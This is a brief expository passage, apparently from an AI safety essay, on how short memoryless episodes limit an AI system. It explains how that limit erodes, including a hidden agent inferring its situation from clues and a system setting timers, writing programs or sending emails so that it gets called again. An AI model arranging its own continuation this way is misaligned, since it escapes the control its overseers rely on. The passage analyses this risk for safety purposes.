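Short episodes without memory limit a system further. A system that stops after one answer cannot take a second step, and without memory it cannot resume yesterday's plan. People can weaken this protection without meaning to, for example by pasting yesterday's answer into today's question. Bengio and colleagues also worry that a hidden agent could work out its situation from clues in the question. When a model has millions of users, someone is nearly always calling it, so having to wait for a question limits each episode much more than it limits the model's total activity.

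All of this holds only if the system cannot control when it is called. If it can set a timer, write a program that calls it or send an email whose reply will start a new episode, it can arrange to run again. An event outside the model would still start each episode, but the system would have arranged for that event, as a person does by setting an alarm before going to bed.
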